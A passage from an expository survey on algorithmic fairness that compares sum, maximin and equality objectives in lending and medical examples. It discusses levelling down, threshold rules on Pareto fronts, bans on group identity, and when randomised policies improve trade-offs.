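The sum and maximin objectives therefore conflict only if a gain for one group means a loss for the other. The bank's profit creates this trade-off in the example, and a fixed budget for subsidising loans would too. The two objectives may still agree despite the trade-off. If B's weaker applicants had scores of 0.55 instead of 0.4, a loan to one of them would cost the bank 0.35 and be worth 3.8, or 10.9 per unit of profit given up. Both planners would then spend all 20 units on group B.

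A limit on the number of loans creates a sharper conflict. Suppose profit does not matter but the bank can make only 100 loans. A planner with the sum objective gives 80 to the strong applicants and 20 to A's weaker ones, which gives A a utility of 5.50 and B a utility of 1.38. A maximin planner lends to all of B's strong applicants, 50 of B's weaker ones and only 30 of A's strong ones, which gives both groups a utility of 2.08. Moving the last 30 loans from A to B lowers A's utility by 2.82 and raises B's by 0.42. Many people would think that a poor exchange, but it isn't levelling down, because B gets the loans that A loses.

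It also matters whether each group can have its own rule. In the loan example, if profit did not count, a shared rule would cause no conflict between the sum and maximin. A score means the same in both groups and a loan has the same value to both, so a shared cut-off of 0.3125 would be best for each. Conflict can arise when the same information means different things in different groups. Liang and colleagues give the example of frequent changes of address, which might signal new job opportunities among high-income borrowers and evictions among low-income ones. A shared rule that rewards frequent moves would then work well for high-income borrowers but badly for low-income ones.

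This may explain part of what Rigobon found when training a single model for everyone. There was a trade-off between average loss and worst-case loss, but more complex models could improve both. A more flexible model can treat different kinds of people differently, which brings it closer to having separate rules.

### How the equality objective levels down

A gap of zero does not determine how well off the groups are. In the loan example, the bank can make the groups equal at any level from −0.50 to 2.50. Equality at 2.50 would mean lending to everyone in B and to about 34 of A's strong applicants, and the bank would lose 25.9. Equality at 1.38 would earn it a profit of 29.8. Both score the same on the fairness measure, so the bank would choose the more profitable one.

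Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe the same mechanism with accuracy in place of profit. Developers normally look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality constraint. Accuracy falls least when they change decisions based on the model's least certain predictions, which occur in both groups. Changing these decisions in favour of the worse-off group and against the better-off group closes the gap with little loss of accuracy. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the other's level would mean changing decisions based on more certain predictions, which reduces accuracy more.

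One example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can first mark more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point, further false alarms become unacceptable. The hospital can still close the remaining gap by marking some white patients as low risk instead of high risk, but some of those patients will have cancers that go unnoticed, and no Black patient will be better off.

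To see whether common tools behave this way, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory code of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census data about income. They used deeper decision trees so that the models could tell the groups apart, and enforced three different parity criteria, one at a time. Each criterion closed the gap partly by raising results for the worse-off group and partly by lowering them for the better-off one. Sample code from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit did the same. The usual fairness report would not have shown this, because it gives only the size of the gap.

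A loss for one group does not prove levelling down, because it might have been necessary for the other group's gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and test whether the loss was necessary by replacing equality with a minimum rate that every group must reach. The worse-off group could then improve without a loss for the other, which suggests that the original loss was avoidable.

The toolkits changed decisions in both groups, whereas the planner in the loan example only refused people in A. This is because nobody in the example scores near the bank's cut-off of 0.667, where changing a decision costs the bank almost nothing. If scores were spread over the whole range, the planner would start with those borderline cases, refusing some in A and accepting some in B.

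In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study a model in which acceptance never leaves an applicant worse off than refusal, and they give fairness a weight between 0 and 1. They prove that as this weight rises, maximin never raises either group's cut-off, while the equality objective never raises the disadvantaged group's cut-off and never lowers the advantaged group's. The result depends on having no limit on the number of acceptances. With only 100 loans to make, maximin did take loans away from group A.

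Both objectives were then applied to the credit scores of white and Black American consumers, which run from 300 to 850. The lender gained 1 from a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default, and every refusal counted as the same harm to the applicant. Both objectives lowered the cut-off for Black applicants. For white applicants, maximin left the cut-off at about 600, while the equality objective raised it to 700 when fairness had a weight of about 0.4.

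Refusing those white applicants also had a delayed cost for the lender. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a second round in which the same people reapplied after their scores had risen by 75 points for repaying, or fallen by 150 for defaulting or 50 for being refused. Under maximin, a policy that gave fairness a small weight led to lower second-round losses for the lender than the policy that was best for it in the first round, because the extra Black borrowers who repaid had become better risks. Under the equality objective, losses on white applicants, who made up 88 per cent of the data, outweighed that gain, and the lender did best by giving fairness no weight. The score changes are assumptions and the simulation stops after one update, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

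### When both groups lose

Group B lost nothing in the loan example, but the worse-off group can also lose, and Liang and colleagues show when this is the only way to close a gap. In one of their examples, a test has two results, and the best rule for both groups is to follow it. The test is less informative about the second group, so this rule gives an error rate of 25 per cent in the first group and 33 per cent in the second. If the test result is the algorithm's only input, the gap shrinks only as the algorithm relies less on the test. The gap vanishes when the algorithm ignores the test, which leaves both groups with an error rate of 50 per cent.

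Liang and colleagues call inputs group-skewed if the same group has the lower error whichever group the designer tries to serve best. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under the rule that is best for it. Apart from some borderline cases, a policy that harms both groups to reduce the gap between them can be on the frontier only if the inputs are group-skewed. A regulator can therefore check for group skew before accepting such a policy. One possible remedy is to collect information that predicts better for the group the present inputs describe badly.

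In practice, both groups may lose simply because a method works poorly. Mittelstadt and colleagues report a study by Dominik Zietlow and others in which most fairness methods for computer vision made groups more equal by lowering the average rate of correct detections in every group. None of the methods had used separate data to estimate error rates, so the models had probably just become worse in general. Using welfare economics, Hu and Chen (2019) similarly found in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that outcomes which parity metrics rate as fairer often left people worse off than outcomes rated less fair, and could harm the groups that the constraints were supposed to help.

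Meta changed how it delivers ads to comply with a discrimination settlement, which set targets for reducing differences between groups in who sees an ad. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the new system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also made ads more expensive to deliver, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The targets did not prevent this. Earlier simulations had indicated the risk and a simple safeguard, which is to require that the total number of times people see the ads not fall.

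### Parfit's objection and the pluralist reply

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must make things better in at least one respect, even when some people lose and nobody gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a government that ends inequality in public housing by abolishing public housing. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to say that something about this is good, which critics find absurd. Their reaction rests on the person-affecting view, that an outcome cannot be better unless it is better for someone.

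In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi use a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, and there are forty units. With equal shares of four, all ten would die, while giving eight people five units each would save them. The sum objective favours saving eight. Under maximin applied to individuals, the two outcomes tie because the worst-off person dies in both. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of saving eight.

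The usual reply is that hardly any egalitarian cares only about equality. A pluralist egalitarian also values people's welfare, and can say that abolishing public housing is better in one respect and much worse overall. Hertweck and colleagues report that Larry Temkin and G. A. Cohen defend equality as the best account of what justice is, even when it requires levelling down. The equality Temkin and Cohen defend covers only what does not result from people's own choices. On their view, justice can still be weighed against other values, so a society might rightly choose a less just outcome because it is better for people. The reply shows that egalitarians need not recommend levelling down, but it does not end the dispute, because someone who holds the person-affecting view will still deny that the levelled-down outcome is better in any respect.

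A pluralist objective is easy to write as a formula: maximise the mean minus k times the gap, where k sets the importance of equality. With two groups of equal size, and A better off, this is

(½ − k) × U_A + (½ + k) × U_B.

If k is below ½, a gain for A still counts in favour of a policy, so levelling down can never be an improvement. At k = ½ the first term disappears and the formula is exactly maximin. Above ½, a gain for A counts against a policy. In the loan example, with 20 units to spend, the planner makes the same choice as under the sum objective until k reaches about 0.27, and then the same choice as under maximin until about 0.65. Above that, the planner starts refusing A's strong applicants. If the groups differ in size, the critical value is the better-off group's share of the population instead of ½, so levelling down appears at a much lower k when the better-off are a small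 minority.

The equality objective used alone has no term for welfare, so the pluralist reply cannot defend it. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the field's reliance on such measures "strict egalitarianism by default", because few of the people who use them have argued for that position. Some people do hold a similar view. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 31 per cent of participants chose a more equal division of money over one that was better for everybody, although such choices were rarer in other experiments.

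### Can levelling down ever help?

Levelling down might also be justified by its later effects, and Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss two kinds of case. In the first, an entrenched advantage limits other people's opportunities. Colleges that have spent heavily on men's sports may be unable to afford the same for women, so any fair solution includes reducing the men's budget somewhat. In the second, levelling down is a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had ruled on same-sex marriage, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support.

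Purpose and social meaning matter in such cases. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closure stand. Black and white residents then had equal access to city pools because neither group had any access, but by closing the pools the city told Black residents that it would rather have no pools than share them.

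Neither justification fits most predictive systems well. Detecting cancer in one patient does not prevent detecting it in another, so worse detection for white patients does not help Black patients. The same is true of the loans in the example, as long as the bank has enough money to lend. If borrowers from A and B were bidding for the same houses, refusing loans to A's applicants might help B's. But the applicants' utility matrix would then be wrong, because it assumes that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else.

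### Putting a floor under each group

The simplest protection is to combine equality with a baseline for each group, which Baumann suggests setting at what the group would get without any fairness requirement. In the loan example, A must then get at least 4.90 and B at least 1.38. The planner can no longer narrow the gap by refusing A's strong applicants, only by lending to B's weaker ones, and ends up with the same policies as under maximin. Because B cannot rise above 2.50, the gap is always at least 2.40, so no policy can meet both baselines and achieve exact equality.

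A floor of this kind also protects advantages that a planner might have good reason to reduce. With only 100 loans to make, maximin took 30 loans from A's strong applicants and raised B to 2.08. If A is guaranteed 4.90, all 60 of its strong applicants must get loans, and the remaining 40 loans raise B only to 1.66. The floor rules out this transfer to B as well as pure waste, and the level it guarantees A is simply what A received when the bank was maximising its profit.

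## Which decision rules lie on the Pareto fronts?

The planners in the loan example had few options because the applicants had only three different scores. If scores can take any value from 0 to 1, a bank has infinitely many possible rules. It could accept everyone above 0.6, only those between 0.4 and 0.7, or half of the applicants at every score, and its rule could differ between groups. Wilms and Heitz proved that if each group may have its own rule, every policy on the Pareto front applies a single threshold to each group's scores. Within each group, the bank accepts either everyone above the threshold (a lower-bound rule) or everyone below it (an upper-bound rule).

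The theorem holds for any sensible bank matrix, any distribution of scores and any applicant matrix, even a different one for each group. The fairness measure can be any single number calculated from the group utilities, so the theorem covers the sum, equality and maximin objectives. It does not cover utilities that vary within a group, or criteria that combine two measures, such as equal true-positive and false-positive rates.

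The policies on the front are also deterministic, meaning two people in the same group with the same score get the same decision. This requires scores without large ties. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, point out that ties are common in practice, because a table of discrete attributes allows only a finite number of combinations. If many applicants score exactly at the threshold, the bank must accept some of them and reject others to reach some points on the front, as it did with A's strong applicants in the loan example.

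### Why only thresholds survive

In their proof, Wilms and Heitz take one group at a time, fix its utility, and look for the rule that earns the bank the most at that utility. Suppose a rule lends to people with a score of 0.5 but refuses some with a score of 0.9. Under the loan matrices, a loan at 0.9 is worth 9.4 to the applicant and 0.7 to the bank, while a loan at 0.5 is worth 3 to the applicant and costs the bank 0.5. If the bank makes one more loan at 0.9 and 3.13 fewer at 0.5, the group's utility stays the same and the bank gains about 2.27. Such exchanges work for any two scores above the applicants' own cut-off of 0.3125. They are possible until everyone with a loan scores at least as high as everyone without one, which is the definition of a lower-bound rule.

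Below a score of 0.3125, a loan harms the applicant. If a rule lends at both 0.2 and 0.5, refusing ten people at 0.2 raises the group's total utility by 18, and refusing six people at 0.5 lowers it by 18. Together these refusals leave the group's utility unchanged, and the bank avoids losses of 14 and 3. The best rule therefore never lends on both sides of 0.3125. Lending only below 0.3125 makes sense if the planner has fixed the group's utility so low that the bank can reach it only by harming applicants. The bank loses the least per unit of harm by lending to the lowest scores first, which produces an upper-bound rule.

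The result also holds for several groups. If one group's rule is not a threshold rule, the bank can replace it with one that gives the group the same utility and earns the bank more. Every group's utility stays the same, and so does any fairness measure based on those utilities, so the original policy was not Pareto-optimal.

There is also a shorter argument. If the bank may use lotteries, the pairs of group utility and bank profit that it can reach in one group form a convex set. Every rule on the edge of a convex set maximises a weighted sum of the two quantities. Let the bank's profit have a weight of 1 and the group's utility a weight of w, which is negative if the planner wants that group's utility to be lower. Accepting someone with score p then adds

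(3p − 2) + w(16p − 5)

to the weighted sum. For any w this is a straight line in p, so it changes sign at most once, and the bank accepts the people on the positive side. An upward slope gives a lower-bound rule and a downward slope an upper-bound rule.

The line also shows that upper bounds can arise only if acceptance is good for people with some scores and bad for people with others in the same group. An upper-bound rule requires the whole expression to be positive at low scores and negative at high ones. The bank loses by accepting someone with p = 0 and gains by accepting someone with p = 1, so the applicants' term must be positive at low scores, negative at high ones, and large enough to outweigh the bank's term at both ends. If acceptance helped everyone in the group, or harmed everyone, the applicants' term would have the same sign at both ends.

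### The thresholds under each objective

The table shows the best rule for a group at different weights. This pattern is derived from the set-up of Wilms and Heitz, who do not describe it for each objective separately. The derivation assumes two groups of equal size that share one utility matrix, with a gain from acceptance that rises with the score, as in the loan example.

| Size of w | Rule if the weight is positive | Rule if the weight is negative |
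|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept above 0.667 | accept above 0.667 |
| 0.05 | accept above 0.592 | accept above 0.795 |
| 0.1 | accept above 0.543 | refuse everyone |
| 0.5 | accept above 0.409 | accept below 0.100 |
| 1 | accept above 0.368 | accept below 0.231 |

The sum objective gives everybody the same positive weight, so both groups always have the same threshold and the planner never needs to know which group an applicant belongs to. As the planner's concern for applicants grows, this threshold falls from the bank's cut-off of 0.667 towards the applicants' cut-off of 0.3125.

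Maximin puts all the weight on the worst-off group, so that group's threshold falls while the other group's stays at 0.667. If the groups become equally well off, the planner has to divide the weight between them, and both thresholds then fall at rates that keep the groups equally well off. In the loan example, the groups never became equally well off, because B was still worse off than A when everyone in B had a loan.

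The equality objective gives the worse-off group a positive weight and the better-off group a negative one. The worse-off group's threshold falls, as under maximin, but the better-off group's threshold rises, reaching 1 at a weight of 1/11. If a gap between the groups remained at a weight of 0.4, the bank would start lending to the better-off group's lowest scorers, whom the loans are expected to harm. In the loan example, the gap closes well before the weight reaches 0.4.

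The sum and maximin never use a negative weight, so under these assumptions their fronts contain only lower-bound rules. The same is true of the pluralist objective, the mean minus k times the gap, if k is at most ½. If applicants with higher scores gained less from acceptance, a positive weight could also produce an upper-bound rule, even under the sum or maximin.

Whether a group's threshold rises or falls depends on whose cut-off is higher. The threshold moves towards the applicants' cut-off if the group's weight is positive and away from it if the weight is negative. In the loan example, the bank's cut-off is higher than the applicants'. If the decision maker's cut-off is lower instead, so that it accepts more people than is good for them, the worse-off group's threshold rises and the better-off group's falls.

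### An equality front made mostly of upper bounds

Wilms and Heitz's synthetic example is of this kind. The decision maker gains 1 from accepting someone with a good outcome, loses 0.5 from accepting someone with a bad one, and gets nothing from a refusal, so its cut-off is 0.33. A decision subject who is accepted gains 1 if the outcome is good and loses 1 if it is bad, so the subjects' cut-off is 0.5. Wilms and Heitz suggest a medical reading, in which a treatment saves the lives of patients who have a disease and causes severe side effects in those who do not. The score is then the chance that a patient has the disease. The two groups are of equal size, with average scores of 0.45 in group 0 and 0.625 in group 1, and the planner wants to minimise the gap in utility between them.

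To find the front, they tried 1,000 thresholds for each group, each as both a lower and an upper bound, which makes four million combinations, and kept those that no other combination dominated. The calculation needs only the distribution of scores in each group, which is much easier to estimate than a model that predicts every individual's score from many features.

The front starts at the policy that is best for the hospital, with a threshold of 0.33 for both groups. As the gap narrows, group 0's threshold rises, which spares some patients a treatment that would probably harm them. Group 1's threshold falls until the hospital treats everyone in that group, including patients it expects to harm. At that point, group 0's threshold is 0.42 and the gap is 0.18. To narrow the gap further, the hospital switches to an upper bound in group 1 and refuses treatment to the patients most likely to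 have the disease. Policies with upper bounds make up the rest of the front, down to a gap of zero.

Wilms and Heitz report that when the gap is zero, the upper-bound policy earns the decision maker significantly more than the best policy with only lower bounds. The approximate figures below come from applying the derivation above to their score distributions.

| Policy | Treated in group 0 | Treated in group 1 | Utility of group 0 | Utility of group 1 | Hospital's utility |
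|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own best | above 0.33 | above 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| End of the maximin front | above 0.50 | above 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| No gap, any thresholds | above 0.44 | below 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| No gap, lower bounds only | above 0.43 | above 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

With an upper bound, the 29 per cent of group 1 who most need treatment go without it. With only lower bounds, 91 per cent of the group go untreated. Both policies lower group 1 to group 0's level and differ only in how the hospital does this and how much it costs. Maximin benefits group 0 slightly more than either policy, does not lower group 1's level and costs the hospital much less.

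### Earlier theorems, and the charge of cherry-picking

In the field's best-known theorems before this work, optimal policies used only lower-bound thresholds. Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2016) and Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) studied decision makers who must satisfy a parity criterion exactly. Whether the criterion is demographic parity, equal true-positive rates or equal false-positive rates, the best policy accepts everyone above a group-specific threshold.

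The newer theorem is consistent with these results. Demographic parity assumes that acceptance is worth the same to everyone, so the subjects' gain never changes sign. Equality of opportunity counts only people who would repay, so the gain is proportional to p and is never negative. Wilms and Heitz reran their synthetic example with the matrix for demographic parity and found lower bounds along the entire front, including where the gap is only partly closed, a case the earlier theorems did not address. Problems arise when designers apply the earlier result to utilities it does not fit. Some methods for computing fronts search only lower-bound rules, and in the medical example such a method would miss most of the true front.

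Favier and Calders treat this behaviour as a fault in the whole approach. A model cherry-picks, in their terms, when it accepts one member of a group but refuses a higher-scoring member of the same group. An upper-bound rule is an extreme case. In their example, a college must achieve equal precision, the share of admitted students who go on to succeed, for men and women. Precision is higher for women because the college holds them to a stricter standard. The college could relax that standard, but it would have to admit many more women before their precision fell to the men's level. It could reach the same level with fewer admissions by choosing women who are almost certain to drop out. This would satisfy the criterion, shut out better-qualified women and seem to confirm a prejudice about the women it did admit.

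Favier and Calders prove that optimisation can lead to cherry-picking even when the decision maker is not using it as a trick to look fair. For demographic parity and for equal true-positive or false-positive rates, there is always an optimal model that does not cherry-pick, whatever measure of performance the decision maker uses. But some quantities, such as precision, improve with both kinds of correct decision, accepting people with good outcomes and refusing people with bad ones. When such a quantity must be equalised, there are some groups and some measures of performance for which every optimal model cherry-picks.

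Group utility under the loan matrix is another such quantity. It rises by 11 when a future repayer gets a loan instead of a refusal, and by 5 when a future defaulter gets a refusal instead of a loan. In general, when the planner equalises group utility, the condition that rules out forced cherry-picking in Favier and Calders's theorem is also the condition for lower bounds in Wilms and Heitz's. Both require that the subjects' gain from acceptance not change sign between p = 0 and p = 1. Favier and Calders derive this condition from the mathematics of dividing a cake fairly, while Wilms and Heitz derive it from exchanges between pairs of scores.

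Favier and Calders expect forced cherry-picking to arise fairly often, because their proof requires predictions to be worse for a minority than for the majority, and poor data on marginalised groups often has that effect. They do not claim that it is common, however, and measuring how often it happens would require almost perfect knowledge of the true probabilities. They also warn that it can be hard to see, because a model trained to satisfy a fairness measure may give less deserving people higher scores, and a lower-bound rule based on those scores would not appear to cherry-pick.

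They advise designers to stop treating fairness as something to optimise, and instead to build a model with accurate scores and then decide openly how to use them for each group. Starting with accurate scores rules out no point on the front in principle, since those scores and group-specific thresholds are enough to reach every point. The objection to optimisation seems too broad. In the medical example, banning upper bounds leaves the planner with the last row of the table, where the hospital turns away nearly all of group 1. Both policies result from the negative weight that the equality objective puts on the better-off group. Maximin is also an optimisation, but with the same patients and scores it never favours a less promising patient over a more promising one in the same group.

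### Group-specific thresholds without group labels

Wilms and Heitz also compared their front with one from a method that Liu and Vicente published in 2022, and found that theirs clearly dominated. Liu and Vicente's method trains a series of models with different balances between accuracy and equal acceptance rates. The comparison used the Adult Income records from the US census to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Neither method used group membership to make predictions. Wilms and Heitz trained an ordinary logistic regression on 5,000 people, then tried 100 × 100 pairs of lower-bound thresholds on another 40,222, using group membership only to apply the thresholds.

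Their policy's knowledge of people's groups at the last step cannot fully explain why it did better than the other method. The other method also did worse at the point of highest accuracy, where the best threshold is 0.5 for both groups and knowing the group does not help. Under its models, acceptance rose gradually around 0.5 instead of jumping.

At a point where acceptance rates differed by only 5 percentage points, the models from Liu and Vicente's method had in effect used correlated features alone to set a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other. Wilms and Heitz expect any method that searches for the best trade-offs to drift towards group-specific thresholds, whether or not its designers intend this, though they call their observation anecdotal. It comes from one dataset and one criterion. Because that criterion was equal acceptance rates, the experiment could not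 have produced upper bounds.

### Group balance and bans on group identity

A policy that cannot reconstruct group membership has to use one rule for everyone. Liang and colleagues show that the resulting loss depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under the rule that is best for it. On a graph with one group's error on each axis, the best rules for the two groups give two points.

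With group-balanced inputs, the front runs from one point to the other, and moving along it helps one group at the other's expense. When inputs are group-skewed, the front extends past the second point to include policies that narrow the gap by harming both groups.

A single score that means the same in both groups is normally group-skewed. The same rule is then best for both groups, so their best points coincide, and without group-specific rules a planner can narrow the gap only by increasing both groups' errors. A ban on group-specific rules doesn't hurt a sum planner, because the best policy has a common threshold even without the ban. It doesn't hurt a maximin planner either if only the groups' errors matter. But if the bank's profit also counts, a maximin planner would want to lower the threshold for the worst-off group alone, which the ban prevents.

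With group-balanced inputs, a ban on using group membership can hurt everyone. In the earlier example of frequent changes of address, suppose half of each income group moves often. Among high-income borrowers, 80 per cent of frequent movers and 20 per cent of the others repay. Among low-income borrowers, these rates are reversed. A rule that lends only to frequent movers misclassifies 20 per cent of high-income borrowers and 80 per cent of low-income ones. The opposite rule reverses these error rates, and lending to everyone misclassifies half of each group. An algorithm that also knows the income group can reduce both error rates to 20 per cent, which is better under all three objectives.

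Liang and colleagues prove a general result about a regulator who controls an algorithm's inputs while somebody else, such as a bank, chooses the algorithm to minimise errors. The regulator can ban an input or blur it, as administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, did in 1997 when they gave the law school's admissions committee applicants' test scores only as intervals. The result covers every regulator who welcomes a change that lowers both groups' errors and the gap between them. Provided that each group's best outcome is no worse for the bank than deciding without any information, excluding group identity makes every such regulator worse off if and only if the other inputs are strictly group-balanced. Strict balance rules out ties between the two groups' errors at either group's best outcome.

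The regulator gains by controlling how the bank can use group identity, for instance by adding noise to only one group's data. Liang and colleagues note that a regulator may still do better by withholding group identity than by revealing it along with all the other inputs in full.

The availability of group identity also affects whether other inputs are worth banning. In another of their examples, half of each group would succeed, and a test identifies these people perfectly in the first group but is right only 60 per cent of the time in the second. Using the test gives error rates of 0 and 40 per cent, and ignoring it gives 50 per cent for both. If group identity is unavailable, any use of the test makes the error rates unequal, so a planner with the equality objective bans it and both groups do worse. If group identity is available, the planner can pass on the second group's results unchanged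 and add noise to the first group's until both error rates are 40 per cent. This is better for both groups than the ban, and only the first group does worse than it would if the test were used in full. Sum and maximin planners would use the test in full in either case.

More generally, as long as group identity is a permitted input, banning another input makes every regulator worse off if that input would change the best decision for some members of the worse-off group. Liang and colleagues apply this to college admissions. If colleges may consider group identity, no regulator of this kind has a reason to ban standardised tests outright, but a regulator who cares enough about the gap might have one if colleges may not. The US Supreme Court has since ruled out the use of race in admissions. By this reasoning, the ruling strengthens the case for dropping the tests, at least for colleges that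 value equality highly.

To apply this, a regulator must determine from limited data which kind of inputs it is dealing with. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, provide statistical tests for this. They estimate the set of error pairs that an algorithm could achieve, using the set's convexity, and then test whether excluding an input is optimal or whether an existing algorithm lies on the front. An algorithm that falls short of the front has a less discriminatory alternative, so the second test could help a rejected job applicant challenge an employer's selection method. The tests assume that the inputs vary smoothly. For inputs that take only a few values, Liu and Molinari add a little random noise to the data, which changes the estimated front slightly.

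## When does randomising decisions improve the trade-off?

Wilms and Heitz proved that every policy on their Pareto front applies a deterministic threshold to each group. In the same year, Gupta and colleagues, including Heitz, argued that randomised policies can reach trade-offs that deterministic ones cannot. Both results can hold because they concern different classes of policy.

### Why a mixture can beat its ingredients

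Suppose a bank uses policy π₁ with probability λ and policy π₂ otherwise, and draws before it looks at the applicant. Each combination of decision and outcome then occurs with the weighted average of its frequencies under the two policies. Expected utility is a sum of those frequencies multiplied by the entries of a matrix, so the bank's utility is

M(π_λ) = λ M(π₁) + (1 − λ) M(π₂),

and each group's utility averages in the same way. The fairness measure may do better than the average, because the gap is convex and the minimum is concave. On a graph of profit against fairness, the mixture therefore lies on the straight line between the two policies or on the better side of it. Under the sum objective it always lies exactly on the line.

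Gupta and colleagues conclude that randomised policies strictly improve the front if and only if the deterministic front has the wrong curvature. The front should be convex for the gap, so that the bank's first concessions narrow the gap the most, and concave for the minimum, so that the first concessions help the worst-off group the most. If the deterministic front curves the other way or has holes, a lottery between policies on either side gives a better trade-off.

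Two corollaries give the conditions under which randomising decisions improves the trade-off. Here, b is the bank's benefit from a good acceptance, such as a repaid loan, and c is its loss from a bad one.

- Under the equality objective, lotteries strictly improve the front if b is much larger than c. As b and c become nearly equal, the randomised and deterministic fronts coincide.
- Under maximin, lotteries strictly improve the front if b is much larger than c and the bank's interests are also opposed to those of at least one group. Otherwise the fronts coincide.

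The measure of opposed interests for group s is

α_s = Σ C(d, y) × C_s(d, y),

where C is the decision maker's utility matrix, C_s is the group's, and the sum runs over the four pairs of decision and outcome. A positive α_s counts as alignment and a negative one as misalignment.

### A lottery that removes the gap

The proposition's proof equates the randomised front with the hull of the deterministic front, the curve that joins its outermost points with straight lines. This is too weak for the gap. In the two-group loan example, suppose the law requires the same rule for both groups.

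| Shared policy | Bank's profit | Utility of A | Utility of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept scores of 0.9 only | 56 | 4.90 | 1.38 | 3.52 |
| Accept nobody | 0 | −0.74 | −0.50 | 0.24 |
| First policy with probability 0.064, otherwise the second | 3.6 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |

At a profit of 3.6, the straight line between the first two policies gives a gap of 0.45, but the lottery between them has no gap. Group A is ahead under one policy and group B under the other, so the two differences cancel in the lottery, whereas the line averages their sizes. Similarly, the lottery's maximin value is above the line when different groups are worst off under the two policies. Lotteries can therefore do better than the proposition implies, and the "only if" half of the proposition does not follow from the proof.

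None of the eight deterministic shared rules possible with three scores removes the gap here. The smallest gap among them is 0.16, at a loss to the bank of 84. The lottery removes the gap, but by levelling down. It refuses 94 per cent of the strong applicants and leaves both groups far worse off than under the bank's own best policy.

The formulas give the same score whether the bank draws once for everybody or separately for each applicant, but the outcomes differ. With a single draw, the groups are equal only in expectation. Usually nobody gets a loan, and occasionally all the strong applicants do, which leaves a gap of 3.52 between the groups. With separate draws, the bank makes about four loans in A and one in B, and with larger groups the averages would be almost equal.

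### Why the bank's matrix does not settle the matter

The corollaries depend on inferring the shape of the front from the bank's matrix, a step that Gupta and colleagues argue for in words but do not derive. They write that when b is much larger than c, a small change in the cut-off changes the bank's utility much more than the applicants', so the rate of exchange between profit and fairness rises and falls irregularly. Their lemma on curvature also mistakenly infers that a curve is convex from a second derivative that is zero or negative, which indicates a concave curve.

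The rate of exchange is easy to write down for a shared cut-off and scores that vary continuously. Raising the cut-off slightly at score t means refusing the people at t. If A is ahead, the gap falls, for each unit of profit lost, by

(applicant's gain at t ÷ bank's gain at t) × (density of A at t − density of B at t) ÷ overall density at t.

The front has the right curvature if this number falls as the cut-off moves away from the one that is best for the bank. The bank's matrix affects only one term, so no condition on b and c alone can determine whether this holds. It also depends on the applicants' matrix and the distribution of scores.

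This check uses two equal-sized groups, A and B, with score densities 2p and 2(1 − p), and the applicants' loan matrix. Three different banks each give up half their maximum profit to narrow the gap, using either one shared cut-off or a lottery between two cut-offs.

| Bank's benefit and loss | Bank's own cut-off | Gap with the best single cut-off | Gap with the best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.667 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
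| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 2.14 | 1.75 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.09 | 3.23 | 1.79 |

Randomising helps most when the benefit far exceeds the loss, as the first corollary implies. But it also helps the bank whose benefit and loss are equal, where the two fronts should coincide. When Gupta and colleagues varied the ratio of b to c on synthetic credit data, they found no gain until b exceeded c. That threshold is evidently specific to their population and matrices.

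The third bank shows why a large benefit tends to leave a hole in the front. At its cut-off of 0.09, it lends to almost everyone, including people whom a loan would harm. Raising the cut-off to 0.3125 spares these people, more of whom are in B, and the gap falls from 4.29 to 3.76. Raising it further does not bring the gap below 3.76 until the cut-off passes about 0.6 and the refusals fall mainly on A's stronger applicants. Over that stretch the bank gives up a quarter of its maximum profit without reducing the gap, which creates a hole that a lottery can bridge. The synthetic datasets of Gupta and colleagues are more extreme. Their lender gains 28.5 from a repaid loan and loses 0.44 on a default, which puts its cut-off at about 0.015. Their employer gains 50 from a good hire and loses 2.5 on a bad one.

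In the loan example, the alignment measure α equals 1 × 10 + (−2) × (−5) = 20, so the bank and the applicants count as aligned, although they disagree about everyone with a score between 0.3125 and 0.667. The sign of α also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Adding 21 to every entry of the applicants' matrix doesn't change anyone's preferences, but it changes α to −1, so the parties count as opponents. Calculating α from each party's gain from acceptance would remove this dependence, but parties who disagree about some applicants could still count as aligned.

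### Why deterministic thresholds can still be enough

Wilms and Heitz allow each group its own rule, so the third bank needs no lottery. If it accepts B's applicants above 0.3125 and A's below 0.784, the gap disappears and the bank keeps 2.63 of its maximum profit of 4.55. The lottery still left a gap of 1.79 at half the maximum profit. The deterministic policy is unattractive because it rejects A's best applicants, but the theorem is about what is optimal under the chosen measure.

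When scores vary continuously, lotteries under a shared rule have an advantage over single cut-offs but not over deterministic rules that are complicated enough. The bank can divide the score range into very thin slices and accept a fixed part of each, which has almost the same effect as accepting that share of people at random. Such a rule might accept a score of 0.7312 and refuse 0.7313. A theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov guarantees that some deterministic rule matches the lottery exactly.

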